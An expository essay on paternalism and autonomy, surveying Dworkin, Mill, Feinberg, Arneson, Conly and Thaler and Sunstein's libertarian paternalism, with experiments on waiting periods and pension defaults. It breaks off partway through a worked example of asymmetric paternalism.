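# Soft paternalism and government by more capable agents

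## Paternalism and personal autonomy

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person without their consent and for their own good. The word comes from the Latin for father. According to *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012), it came into use in the late nineteenth century, mostly to describe the benevolence of kings, factory owners and slave owners towards the people under them. Philosophers now apply it to benevolent restraint by anyone, whether a state, a hospital or a spouse. Few of them accept or reject every form of it. *Recent Work on: Paternalism* (Begon) observes that much of the current debate is about what the word should cover and what, if anything, makes paternalism wrong.

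A country fines drivers who do not wear a seat belt. A doctor withholds a fatal diagnosis to spare the patient despair. An employer enrols all new staff in a pension plan, and anyone who would rather have the money now can leave by filling in a form. In each of these cases, somebody acts for other people's benefit without asking them first. Which of the three are paternalistic?

### Dworkin's three conditions

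Many discussions start from a definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that one person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

1. Interference: the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Absence of consent: Y has not consented to it.
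3. Benevolent reason: X's only reason is the belief that it will be good for Y, which includes sparing Y a loss.

The seat-belt law interferes with drivers, since imposing a requirement on someone is one of Dworkin's clear cases of interference, and it binds drivers who never agreed to it. Whether it is passed for a paternalistic reason is harder to settle, because legislators may want both to save drivers' lives and to save the public the cost of treating their injuries. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in his definition is too strict. Grill raises the same problem with the ban on drunk driving, which protects drunk drivers and everybody else on the road. Grill describes one possible solution, which is to call reasons paternalistic instead of laws. Counting the driver's own safety as a ground for the fine is then paternalistic, and a critic of paternalism can set that ground aside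 and see whether the others are enough to support the law.

A doctor who withholds bad news for the patient's own good forbids nothing and threatens nobody, but Dworkin still counts the silence as interference. He puts withholding information that a person has a right to have in the same class as lying and the threat of force. He also requires only the absence of consent, rather than an objection, so that his definition covers a patient who doesn't know there is anything to refuse. The case therefore qualifies as paternalism, but applying the definition requires first settling what patients have a right to know, which is a moral question. Dworkin accepts that a definition that depends on such answers is not purely descriptive. If the patient had asked to hear no bad news, the doctor's silence would not be paternalistic, because genuine consent takes an act out of paternalism altogether, much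 as it makes surgery something other than an assault.

Writers disagree about whether automatic enrolment in a pension plan is paternalistic. The employer has a benevolent reason if it wants staff to have enough to live on in old age, and it enrols them without asking first. A worker's staying in the plan might be read as silent agreement, but that reading is weak where people stay because they never got round to the form. It is harder to decide whether the plan interferes with workers. A compulsory scheme such as Social Security in the United States takes contributions whether the worker likes it or not, whereas the employer's plan takes nothing from a worker who opts out. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines the term as restricting people's liberty for their own good and against their will, which excludes automatic enrolment.

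The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein nonetheless call their programme of such measures "libertarian paternalism". It is libertarian because people stay free to choose, and paternalist because the aim is the chooser's own good. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes automatic enrolment, like warnings and reminders, as "freedom-preserving". Dworkin argues that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" here without losing anything important. Grill agrees about measures that truly do not interfere, but points out that some proposals attach small or even substantial burdens to the disfavoured option, and that no clear line divides imposing a burden from preventing a choice.

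A one-page form is a burden on staff who want to leave the pension plan, and so is a form that takes an afternoon or that they can file only in January. Whether the plan is paternalistic in Dworkin's sense therefore depends partly on how hard it is to leave. In the wider sense, which includes steering as well as interference, the plan is paternalistic however easy it is to leave.

### Judging another person unfit to choose

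A rival account defines paternalism by the attitude behind an act rather than by interference. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, because they assume their own judgement is better. This does not require coercion. Begon retells Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend build shelves because it would do the friend good to learn carpentry, and who doubts that the friend would learn without the push. The refusal is paternalistic even though it restricts nothing and breaks no duty. So is hiding a smoker's cigarettes without permission, even if the smoker has said they want to give up and the person hiding the cigarettes doubts the smoker's willpower rather than their judgement.

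On Jonathan Quong's (2011) definition, A acts paternalistically towards B when A tries to benefit B in a decision B faces, and does so because of a negative judgement about B's ability to handle that decision well, supposing B has the relevant information. The failings Quong has in mind are in practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotion, not blameless ignorance. Quong also drops Shiffrin's requirement that A feel superior. Quong's reason, as Cholbi explains in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), is that a person can doubt a friend's willpower without thinking their own any stronger. Cholbi is not persuaded, since the person who steps in still supposes they are better placed than the friend to achieve what the friend wants.

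On either version, the pension case depends on what the employer thinks of the staff. An employer who enrols them because they would otherwise put it off for years has judged their willpower to be weak, even if they are free to leave. An employer who enrols everyone in an identical plan to save paperwork has made no such judgement. Quong holds that the paternalist wrongs an adult by treating them as if they lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to pursue their own good, and so giving them a lower standing.

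Peter de Marneffe, whose objections Begon reports, replies that governments often substitute their own judgement for the citizen's, as when they set speed limits, and that thinking someone mistaken about their own good implies only that their rationality is imperfect, like everyone else's. David Enoch goes further, arguing that whether a person is likely to choose badly is a question of fact, and that it cannot be morally wrong to believe what the evidence supports. He still objects to acting on that belief, because a person's autonomy gives others a reason to keep it, however well founded, out of their decisions about how to treat that person.

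Enoch's account is better than the one it revises, and the difference matters most when one agent really is more capable than the other. If paternalism were wrong only because it involved a mistakenly low opinion of someone, a more capable agent whose low opinion was accurate would do nothing wrong. On Enoch's account, the accuracy of that opinion is not enough to justify paternalism.

### Autonomy as a capacity and as a right

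Autonomy is governing one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four senses of the word that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished: the ability to govern oneself, the state of exercising that ability, an ideal of character, and the right to govern oneself. Arguments about paternalism rely mainly on the ability and the right.

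Autonomy as a capacity is the power to reflect on one's options and to act on values that are in some sense one's own. It seems to come in degrees, and it can vary from one part of life to another. A smoker, for example, may run their affairs well but be unable to give up cigarettes. Autonomy as a right is a claim that others let one's decision settle the matter. Daniel Groll, another of the philosophers Begon discusses, illustrates this claim with a doctor who treats a competent patient's refusal as one consideration among many, weighs them all, and ends up doing what the patient asked. The patient still has a grievance, because the refusal was meant to exclude the other considerations and the doctor only gave it a heavy weight.

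People who have the capacity to make a decision normally have the right to make it, but in 2021 the English Court of Appeal decided a case in which two teenagers had the capacity without the right. E was 16 years and 8 months old and F was 17 years and 5 months (Granet, 2021, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*). Both were Jehovah's Witnesses who needed emergency treatment and refused blood on religious grounds. F's chance of a bleed was under 10%, but a bleed would probably require surgery and a transfusion within 30 to 60 minutes. Nobody disputed that both had the capacity to decide, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *A predilection not a presumption*. The High Court had nevertheless declared that doctors could lawfully give blood to prevent serious injury or death, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeals. No crisis arose in either case (39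 Essex Chambers, 2021, *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)*).

English law treats adults differently. In 2002 the High Court considered the case of Miss B, a 43-year-old woman paralysed from the neck down, whose doctors would not switch off her ventilator. The judge found that she had the capacity to ask for this, although it meant certain death, and ruled that treating her against her wishes was an unlawful trespass, as The Independent's *Miss B* reported. E and F also had capacity, but the final decision was not theirs.

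An adult under heavy pressure from others may have little real independence in a decision but still have a right to make it, because respect requires others to treat adults above some threshold of basic competence as autonomous. Evidence that people choose badly therefore bears on their capacity for autonomy, but it takes a further argument to draw conclusions about their right to it.

### Mill's harm principle

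The best-known defence of that right is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), written before "paternalism" was a common word. Mill holds that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle limits the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, but it leaves people free to argue, plead and warn. Mill exempts children and what he calls "backward states of society". The second exemption concedes a good deal to rule by the more able, since Mill thinks despotism is legitimate in such societies if it aims at improvement and achieves it.

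The principle must distinguish self-regarding conduct, which affects only the person who engages in it and others who consent, from other-regarding conduct, which affects the interests of people who have not consented. Mill foresaw the objection that nobody lives in isolation, so no such line exists. A man who ruins his health or fortune, the objection goes, also hurts his family and sets a bad example. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill replies that the test is whether the conduct breaks a definite duty to someone or carries a definite risk of damage. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Similarly, a spendthrift who cannot pay his debts is accountable to his creditors for the debts, but not for the extravagance itself. Mill thinks society can bear the inconvenience of vaguer harms for the sake of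 freedom.

Mill's distinction between definite damage to others and mere inconvenience settles many cases but leaves others open. For example, it is unclear whether an unbelted driver's hospital bill is a definite damage to the taxpayer or only an inconvenience. Grill thinks the problem of defining where a person's own choice should be decisive is largely unsolved. Mill's practical argument for leaving people a wide area of choice rests partly on his belief that they know their own interests best.

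Mill's principle counts against the seat-belt law to the extent that the law is justified by the driver's own good. Whether it also counts against the pension plan depends largely on which half of Mill's sentence one stresses. Cholbi finds two objections in that sentence. The first is to restricting what people may do, which does not apply to automatic enrolment. The second is to moving people by anything except reasons, since Mill permits persuading and entreating but rules out compulsion. A default that works because people leave forms unfilled neither compels nor persuades them, so Mill's text does not settle whether the plan is objectionable.

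### Means and ends

How much a paternalist must claim to know depends on whether they interfere with people's means or their ends. Paternalism about means corrects the way people pursue goals they already have. Dworkin's example is a driver who prefers safety to convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt; a seat-belt law gets that driver what they want. Paternalism about ends overrides the goals themselves. A motorcyclist who knows the risk of riding without a helmet but prefers the wind in their hair to greater safety has made no factual mistake, so anyone who forces them to wear one must hold that they care about the wrong things.

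Means paternalism seems much more modest than ends paternalism. It requires knowledge of things like crash statistics, compound interest or procrastination, and it leaves the choice of goals to the person. Thaler and Sunstein count their programme as means paternalism because they want to make people better off as those people themselves judge it. Automatic enrolment also lets people opt out, and many readers will consider that enough to make it harmless.

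The case for soft paternalism in pensions rests on the general premise that someone who knows better than other people how to reach their goals may arrange their choices without asking them. This premise seems to become stronger, and to apply to more of life, as the gap in knowledge widens. If it is sound, could soft paternalism, which leaves people free to choose, justify rule by those who know better, whether they are experts, officials or machines far more able than any person?

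## Hard and soft paternalism

"Soft" paternalism can mean interfering only with choices people do not make voluntarily, as when a nurse holds down a delirious patient. It can also mean steering people towards a choice they can easily reject, as automatic enrolment in a pension plan does. A policy can fit one meaning without the other. The patient cannot opt out, and a worker who would rather have the money now may have thought the matter through.

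In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Feinberg (1986) gave the standard version of the distinction based on voluntariness. Soft paternalists, he writes, hold that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalists would also protect competent adults from the results of fully voluntary choices. Sunstein instead distinguishes the two by the costs they impose on choosers. In a 2014 definition quoted by the economist Grossmann (2026) in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, he describes soft paternalism as "essentially libertarian" because it preserves freedom of choice.

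The labels "weak" and "strong" add to the confusion. Some writers use them as synonyms for Feinberg's "soft" and "hard", whereas Dworkin uses "weak" for paternalism about means and "strong" for paternalism about ends. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, warns that people who mix up the terms may endorse a policy because they wrongly think it overrides no voluntary choice.

### The unsafe bridge

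The standard example of soft paternalism comes from the last chapter of *On Liberty*. A man starts to cross a bridge that the authorities have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

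Suppose next that there is time to warn the walker, and that the bridge is dangerous but might hold. Mill then allows only a warning, because nobody but the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin imagines a man walking towards an unsafe bridge who speaks only Japanese. A rescuer who speaks no Japanese can't warn him, even with plenty of time. A soft paternalist would hold the man back until someone can find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, then let him go if he does know and wants to die. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him even then.

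Mill says that rescuers should warn the walker but not stop him if the harm is uncertain. He does not say what they should do if the walker knows that the bridge will collapse. Feinberg thinks that anyone with Mill's basic attitudes would let the man cross, provided that nobody else's interests are directly harmed.

Seizing the walker takes away his option of crossing, so by Sunstein's measure the rescue is hard paternalism for as long as it lasts. Yet hardly anyone objects. The force is acceptable because it carries out the walker's own wish.

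### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg builds his theory on that thought. He argues that a choice resulting from ignorance, coercion or drugs may be as foreign to the person as a choice somebody else made for them. He calls such choices "the genuine choices of no one at all". If a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs suddenly tries to cut his own throat with a butcher's knife, whoever stops him is protecting him from the drug. Feinberg therefore doubts that soft paternalism is really paternalism. He would prefer to call it "soft anti-paternalism" and keeps the usual name only because everyone else uses it.

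Feinberg lists several things that can make a choice less than voluntary. The person may be incompetent, for example because of delusions. They may be coerced, which for Feinberg covers both a threat at gunpoint and the pressure a hard bargainer can put on someone in a weak position. They may be manipulated by hypnotic suggestion or other subtle means, or mistaken about the facts or the likely consequences. They may also be affected by a passing condition such as exhaustion, rage, depression, drink, pain or lack of time.

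Hardly anyone makes a choice free of all these defects, and Feinberg does not require it. He sets a threshold that depends on what is at stake. A headache does not invalidate a decision to take an aspirin, but a severe one might invalidate consent to something that demands close attention to detail.

The threshold rises with the gravity and probability of the possible harm. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but should not grab the knife. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows what it is. Similarly, a drunk about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he takes for a warm, deep pool needs only a warning. If the water is deep enough to drown in, a bystander should question him carefully before letting him go ahead.

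The threshold also rises when the harm is irrevocable, since nobody can correct a mistake about whether the person really chose it. Death is irrevocable, so Feinberg wants strict tests for any decision to die. He would still apply a less strict standard to an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness than to a depressed young person, because death may do the old patient little harm.

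Soft paternalists demand more of a choice when it is dangerous, which seems odd if all that matters is whether the choice is the person's own. The stricter standard may really reflect concern for people's welfare. Feinberg answers that soft paternalists aim to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to risk, so a harmless mistake, such as choosing the wrong jam, does not call for the stricter standard.

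That answer is good only if, as Feinberg insists, the threshold depends on the size of the danger and not on the observer's opinion of the goal. A rescuer who knows of a safer way to the same goal should point it out, because ignorance of it makes the choice less voluntary. If the person still prefers the dangerous way, the rescuer must stand aside. Feinberg allows one exception, for preferences so bizarre that they suggest the person is insane.

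### Where the two distinctions part

Since the two distinctions are independent, a policy can be soft in one sense and hard in the other.

| | Leaves options open at little cost | Removes options or makes them costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets choices that are not substantially voluntary** | A warning label on a bottle of poison, for buyers who do not know what it contains | Restraining a delirious patient who is pulling out a drip |
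| **Targets voluntary, informed choices** | Enrolling smokers who know the risks in a course on giving up, which they can cancel with one click | Banning cigarettes for adults who know the risks and want to smoke |

The poison label is soft in both senses, and the cigarette ban is hard in both. Mill thinks the law may require the label because any buyer would want to know that the drug is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would always add to the expense and sometimes prevent people with a legitimate use for the drug from getting it.

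The course for smokers is soft paternalism in Sunstein's sense because it is easy to leave, but its purpose is to change a decision that the smokers made knowingly. Feinberg might not object, since his principle is chiefly a limit on the criminal law. The philosopher Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg even accepts that a government may tax cigarettes partly to discourage people from harming themselves. But nobody can defend the course as they would defend restraining the delirious patient, by saying that the choice was not really the smoker's, so its defence has to rest on how easily smokers can leave.

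How easy it must be to opt out is a matter of degree. Mill points out that a higher price amounts to a prohibition for people who cannot pay it and a penalty for those who can. He concludes that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get would be justifiable only if a complete ban were. He does accept taxing it to raise revenue that the state needs anyway.

### Waiting periods

Several American states make people wait before they can take home a gun they have bought, and governments in various countries impose delays on abortion, sterilisation or divorce. These rules are hard to place in the table. They fit Feinberg's idea of soft paternalism because they are meant to catch impulsive decisions, but they apply equally to someone who decided months ago. They also leave every option open, as Sunstein's idea requires, although waiting is a burden, and a heavy one for some people.

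One hope is that these measures will make harsher ones unnecessary. If people have had time to reflect, others may be more willing to leave them alone. Grossmann tested this with a game in which a player sees 25 boxes and decides how many to open. Each box is worth $20, but one, chosen at random, contains a "curveball" that wipes out all winnings. A player who opens *n* boxes keeps the money with probability 1 − *n*/25, so the expected winnings are 20*n*(1 − *n*/25) dollars, which is highest, at $124.80, for 12 or 13 boxes.

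The subjects of the experiment were the people who made rules for the player. In November 2023, 2,702 members of a survey panel representative of the United States population each said how many boxes the player should open and how many they thought the average player would open. They could then set a cap on the number, or enter 25 to set no limit. They knew that a real player might have to follow their rule. Grossmann assigned them at random to four versions:

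- The player decides at once (639 rule-makers).
- The player learns the rules and decides a day later (717).
- The player decides at once but may revise the decision a day later (656).
- The rule-maker chooses whether the player decides at once or a day later, as well as setting the cap (690).

Giving players time to reflect did not lead rule-makers to allow them more freedom. The average cap was 17.4 boxes when the player decided at once and 17.7 when the player had to wait, and Grossmann's statistical tests rule out a difference as large as 1.5 boxes. In his Bayesian analysis, the data are about twelve times more probable if the delay had no effect than if it had one. Yet the rule-makers expected the delay to change behaviour, predicting that the average player would open about 11.1 boxes after a day's wait, compared with 12.2 without one.

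Rule-makers who could impose a delay did not use it in place of a cap. Of this group, 38.7% made the player wait, and they set caps no looser than the others did. Overall, 78.0% of the group restricted the player in some way, compared with 67.9% of those who could only set a cap. Grossmann concludes that waiting periods are "add-on restrictions". In this experiment, at least, offering people a softer tool led to more regulation in total.

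The game differs from the decisions for which governments usually impose delays. Its rules are simple and it stirs no strong feelings, so a player who decides at once already chooses voluntarily by any ordinary standard, and waiting an extra day makes the choice little more voluntary. Grossmann accepts that the result may not apply to guns or abortion, and that officials might combine rules less freely if they had to pay for each extra one.

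On average, the rule-makers thought the player should open 9.6 boxes and expected the typical player to open 11.4. Opening 12 or 13 maximises expected winnings, so the players they thought too daring would have been cautious by that measure. Most rule-makers did set the cap above their own ideal number, which left players some room to act on a different view.

### Doubts about the voluntariness line

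People who oppose paternalism want the line between voluntary and involuntary choices to permit a rescuer to turn back the man on the bridge, but to forbid the state to override an informed motorcyclist who dislikes helmets. Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, examines Feinberg's way of drawing the line and several alternatives. He concludes that most antipaternalist views depend on the distinction, but that it is surprisingly difficult to draw in a satisfying way.

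Feinberg's discussion of heroin shows how hard it is to decide how well someone must understand a risk to accept it voluntarily. He imagines a man who knows that the drug is addictive, can afford a lifelong supply and is willing to die early after a short life of pleasure. Feinberg says that even this man's choice may not be voluntary enough if he knows the risk only in a dim, intellectual way. Perhaps he should first talk to advanced addicts in their squalid rooms. But if a voluntary choice requires a vivid sense of what could go wrong, few smokers, motorcyclists or borrowers would pass the test, and the state could restrict most risky conduct and call it soft paternalism. If knowing the bare facts is enough, the state must let people ruin their lives even when they can recite the statistics but have never taken them in.

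Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, accuses Feinberg of exploiting this vagueness. Feinberg wants to show that hard paternalism is superfluous because more palatable grounds can justify every reasonable restriction. Pope replies that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. Pope wants governments to admit when they override voluntary choices, so that the public can debate their reasons.

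The charge is fair in the heroin example, since the law normally requires much less of a person making a decision than a visit to addicts. But the line between soft and hard paternalism still matters, because if the man still wants the drug after the visit, Feinberg would let him take it and a committed hard paternalist would not.

Feinberg also defends some apparently paternalistic laws by finding another purpose for them. He suggests that pension contributions are compulsory because most people badly want a secure old age, and the scheme can provide one at a reasonable cost only if everyone takes part. The unwilling must then contribute for the sake of the others. This account is plausible. Feinberg openly says that he looks for such purposes because the liberal case against paternalism would suffer if good laws turned out to rest mainly on paternalistic grounds.

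### Arneson's defence of hard paternalism

Arneson thinks some good laws do rest on such grounds. One example is a law requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. A follower of Feinberg could say that it protects hikers who forget the danger, taxpayers who would pay for the injured, and hunters who would feel remorse. To remove these reasons, Arneson supposes that every hiker knows the risk and some enjoy it, that all hikers must carry insurance, and that the hunters take due care and feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible, and the only reason left for it is the good of the hikers.

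More broadly, Arneson argues that soft paternalists make a "fetish" of voluntary choice, which exposes them to attack from both stricter opponents of paternalism and hard paternalists. The stricter opponents would protect any free choice by a competent adult, however ill-informed. Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty over their own life to a nation's over its territory. But Arneson observes that nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government has based its policies on false theories. Soft paternalists must therefore explain why a false belief should cancel a person's sovereignty. If they answer that interference would spare the person harm, hard paternalists can give the same reason for overriding a voluntary choice.

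Feinberg has a better answer, that turning back the man on the bridge does what the man himself wants. This answer handles simple mistakes of fact well, but it works less well for another of Arneson's cases, in which a driver impulsively decides to race along a foggy road, is proud of being that sort of person, and resents anyone who tries to stop him.

Arneson also raises a question of fairness. Some people, through no fault of their own, are much worse than others at making decisions, and even their voluntary choices tend to turn out badly. Laws that override such choices would help these people most, and they are more likely than good choosers to be badly off already. So antipaternalism looks to him like "an ideology of the good choosers". The argument assumes that lawmakers choose better for bad choosers than bad choosers would for themselves.

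The hardest case for Feinberg is a man Arneson calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has suffered some disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or learning that someone else adopted the rabbit he had picked out at the animal shelter. He is sane and knows that he would get over it, but he wants to kill himself anyway. Under Feinberg's principle, nobody may stop Tom by force once his choice is voluntary enough. In practice, Feinberg's strict tests for irrevocable decisions would justify holding Tom back for a good while, and very few people in his position would pass them. But Arneson stipulates that Tom passes them, and most readers will still want to stop him.

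These cases give us strong reason to reject an absolute ban on hard paternalism. But they do not show that the state may override voluntary choices whenever it would do people good, since the hiker only has to put on a red jacket and Tom stands to lose his life over a trifle. Arneson stresses that interferences differ enormously in how much self-government they take away, from a seat-belt rule to a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice. He claims that hard paternalism can be acceptable and even required, but not that it is generally a good policy.

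### Conly's case for coercion

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, goes further. She holds that autonomy is "not all that valuable" and defends what she calls coercive paternalism, meaning laws that force people to do what is good for them. Her argument has six steps:

1. People often defeat their own goals through errors in reasoning that they cannot cure by taking more care.
2. It is right to use force to stop someone from doing themselves grave harm by mistake. If a man is about to drink anti-freeze in the belief that it is a sports drink, and does not believe the warning, Conly would grab his arm.
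3. Many everyday choices, such as smoking, are in essence the same as drinking the anti-freeze.
4. Milder remedies do too little. Despite public education, people still take up smoking. Despite high prices, about 20% of American adults smoked when Conly wrote, and she thinks it a good bet that most of them wished they did not.
5. There is no natural boundary between rational and irrational thinking, between being informed and being ignorant, or between a prohibitive tax and a ban. None of these can therefore mark the limit of permissible paternalism.
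6. The only test left is whether a law gives people more than it takes from them, including its psychological and social costs.

Conly concludes that governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory saving and limit how much individuals can borrow. In her fifth step, she agrees with Mill that a deterrent tax differs from a ban only in degree. Mill inferred that such a tax is as hard to justify as a ban, whereas Conly infers that if the tax is acceptable, the ban may be too.

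The argument is weakest at the third step. The man with the anti-freeze does not want to drink it, so his rescuer needs to know only what is in the bottle, but some smokers do want to smoke and know what it may do to them. To treat them as mistaken, Conly must say either that they have not really taken in the facts or that they are wrong to value the pleasure above the extra years. Feinberg warns against the second claim in particular. Some people prefer a short, exciting life to a long and careful one, and an observer who calls them unreasonable is often judging their risks by the observer's own goals. A ban would apply to these smokers as well as to those who want to stop.

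Conly has a stronger case where smokers wish they had never started. A ban would help them do what they want, whereas Feinberg's principle may rule it out, since he accepts that some weak-willed acts are fully voluntary. But the state could help these smokers without binding everyone, for instance by letting them sign a register that obliges shops to refuse them cigarettes. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* gives the liberal condition that the state must use the least intrusive feasible option. Conly would answer that milder measures leave too many people smoking. How many is too many depends on how bad it is to override the people who want to smoke. Someone who values autonomy more than she does could accept her cost–benefit test and still reject the ban.

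The fifth step is also open to question, because the law can draw a defensible boundary between voluntary and involuntary acts even where no natural one exists. Courts have to rule that a confession, will or contract was either voluntary or not, although, as Feinberg notes, the pressures and confusions behind it are matters of degree.

Conly would leave the power to restrict people's choices with an elected government, not give it to the wise. She argues that errors in reasoning are a general human weakness, so they don't entitle any group to govern the rest. This argument depends on everyone having the weakness, so it would not apply to an agent that reasoned much better than everybody else.

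## What libertarian paternalism proposes

Thaler and Sunstein agree with Conly that people make predictable mistakes, but they would rather rearrange people's options than ban the harmful ones. Their five-page paper, *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), makes this case to economists, many of whom considered "paternalistic" an insult.

### The argument of 2003

The argument starts from the claim that people often fail to choose what is best for them. Thaler and Sunstein say that the opposite view is either true by definition, because whatever a person chooses counts as best, or testable and false. People misjudge probabilities, give different answers when the wording of a problem changes, and put too much weight on the present. In a study by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled investment portfolios: their own, and two that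 copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. The study shows that employees gained little by choosing for themselves, but it doesn't show that a planner would have chosen well, because the median portfolio came from colleagues and not from an expert.

The next premise is that somebody often has to decide how to present the options. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She can arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. They ask whether anyone would recommend either of the last two. They later called such settings "choice architecture", a term that covers the order and wording of options and the default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing.

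Their last premise is that arranging options doesn't force anyone to do anything. A customer who wants dessert can walk past the fruit. They conclude that companies and governments may steer people towards what is good for them, provided people can easily choose otherwise. In 2003 they called a choice inferior if people would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. Sunstein now says the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Philosophers dispute what that phrase means.

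Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* gave these measures their popular name. A nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or much altering economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", according to the definition quoted in a 2016 paper also called *Libertarian Paternalism*. One of the earliest examples was Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow, which invites employees to commit to saving a larger share of their pay each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their saving from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years.

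### Unavoidable and deliberate influence

Thaler and Sunstein call the anti-paternalist position "incoherent" in an important respect, because some paternalism is inevitable. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003) makes the same claim at greater length. But the shorter article uses "paternalism" in two senses. It defines a paternalistic policy as one selected with the goal of influencing people's choices for their benefit, and later describes "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices" as often unavoidable. Those effects may well be unavoidable, but a policy can be chosen for other reasons. Although the cafeteria director must put the food in some order, she could choose the one that keeps the queue moving or let the customers vote on it. Neither policy is paternalistic by the article's definition, and neither is among the three options it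 gives her.

Thaler and Sunstein could reply that once the director knows how the order of the food affects people's diets, she is responsible for that effect whatever her reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks existing arrangements are neutral. An employer who keeps a sign-up form, knowing that half the new staff will not return it, has also made a decision that affects their retirement. But being responsible for an effect does not entitle the employer to decide what is good for the staff.

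Employers could avoid setting a default by requiring every new employee to answer yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein say that this is another way of arranging the choice, and that it has a paternalistic element because many employees would rather not decide. But by their own definition, the requirement is paternalistic only if the employer is trying to steer employees, and an employer that requires an answer because it does not know what its staff want is not doing that.

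Many nudges are also optional. Nobody has to send a reminder or print a warning. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that moving desserts to a separate counter might help diners who would resist cake if it were not in front of them, but nobody has to do that either. Sunstein now distinguishes optional nudges from unavoidable ones. He tells antipaternalists that some choice architecture will always nudge people, and he defends the optional nudges by arguing that they make people's lives easier and better. The case for optional nudges depends on how much good they do and how easily people can avoid them.

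### Why people stay with the default

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan, a type of workplace pension account. Employees originally had to sign up. The company later enrolled new staff automatically unless they opted out, and left the plan's economic features unchanged. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after the change and found that initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%.

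Inertia is one explanation, since people put off leaving a plan just as they put off joining one. Employees may also take the default as advice, assuming that someone has worked out what suits most people. Madrian and Shea thought both mechanisms were at work. A third possibility is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Workers who have to sign up would see contributions as a loss of pay, while those already enrolled would see leaving as the loss of a pension.

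An experiment in Afghanistan helps to separate these explanations. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further tests, they concluded that the effect came mainly from a bias towards the present and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Both are forms of inertia. Critics who call defaults manipulative object mainly to those that work through inertia, since a default that works as advice at least gives people a reason to follow it.

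Inertia also makes it hard to tell whether a default suits people. Thaler and Sunstein suggest three approaches for planners who cannot measure welfare directly: choose what most people would choose if asked, make everyone choose, or pick the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. The last is unreliable if people stay with whatever they are given. Madrian and Shea found that many automatically enrolled workers kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Still, people do leave a default that is far from what they want. Beshears, Laibson and colleagues (2023) found that in a plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12% of pay, only a quarter of employees were still at that rate after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

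### The test of asymmetric paternalism

A default helps some people and inconveniences others. In the same year as Thaler and Sunstein's articles, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a way of weighing the two groups. They call a regulation asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who would otherwise choose badly and costs people who choose well little or nothing. Such a policy is worth adopting if

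*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + ΔΠ > 0

where the money amounts are averages per person and

- *p* is the share of people who would make the mistake;
- *B* is the net benefit to each of them;
- *C* is the net cost to each person who would have chosen well anyway;
- *I* is the cost of putting the policy into effect;
- ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers. Inertia keeps 400 of them out of a pension plan that would make each of them $500 better off. Another 500 would enrol without prompting. The remaining 100 have good reason to stay out, perhaps because they are paying off expensive debts. The company can enrol everyone by default and let workers opt out at a cost of $5 each in time and trouble, or it can make the plan compulsory, which would cost each of those 100 workers $3,000. Either policy costs $2,000 to administer and leaves profits unchanged.

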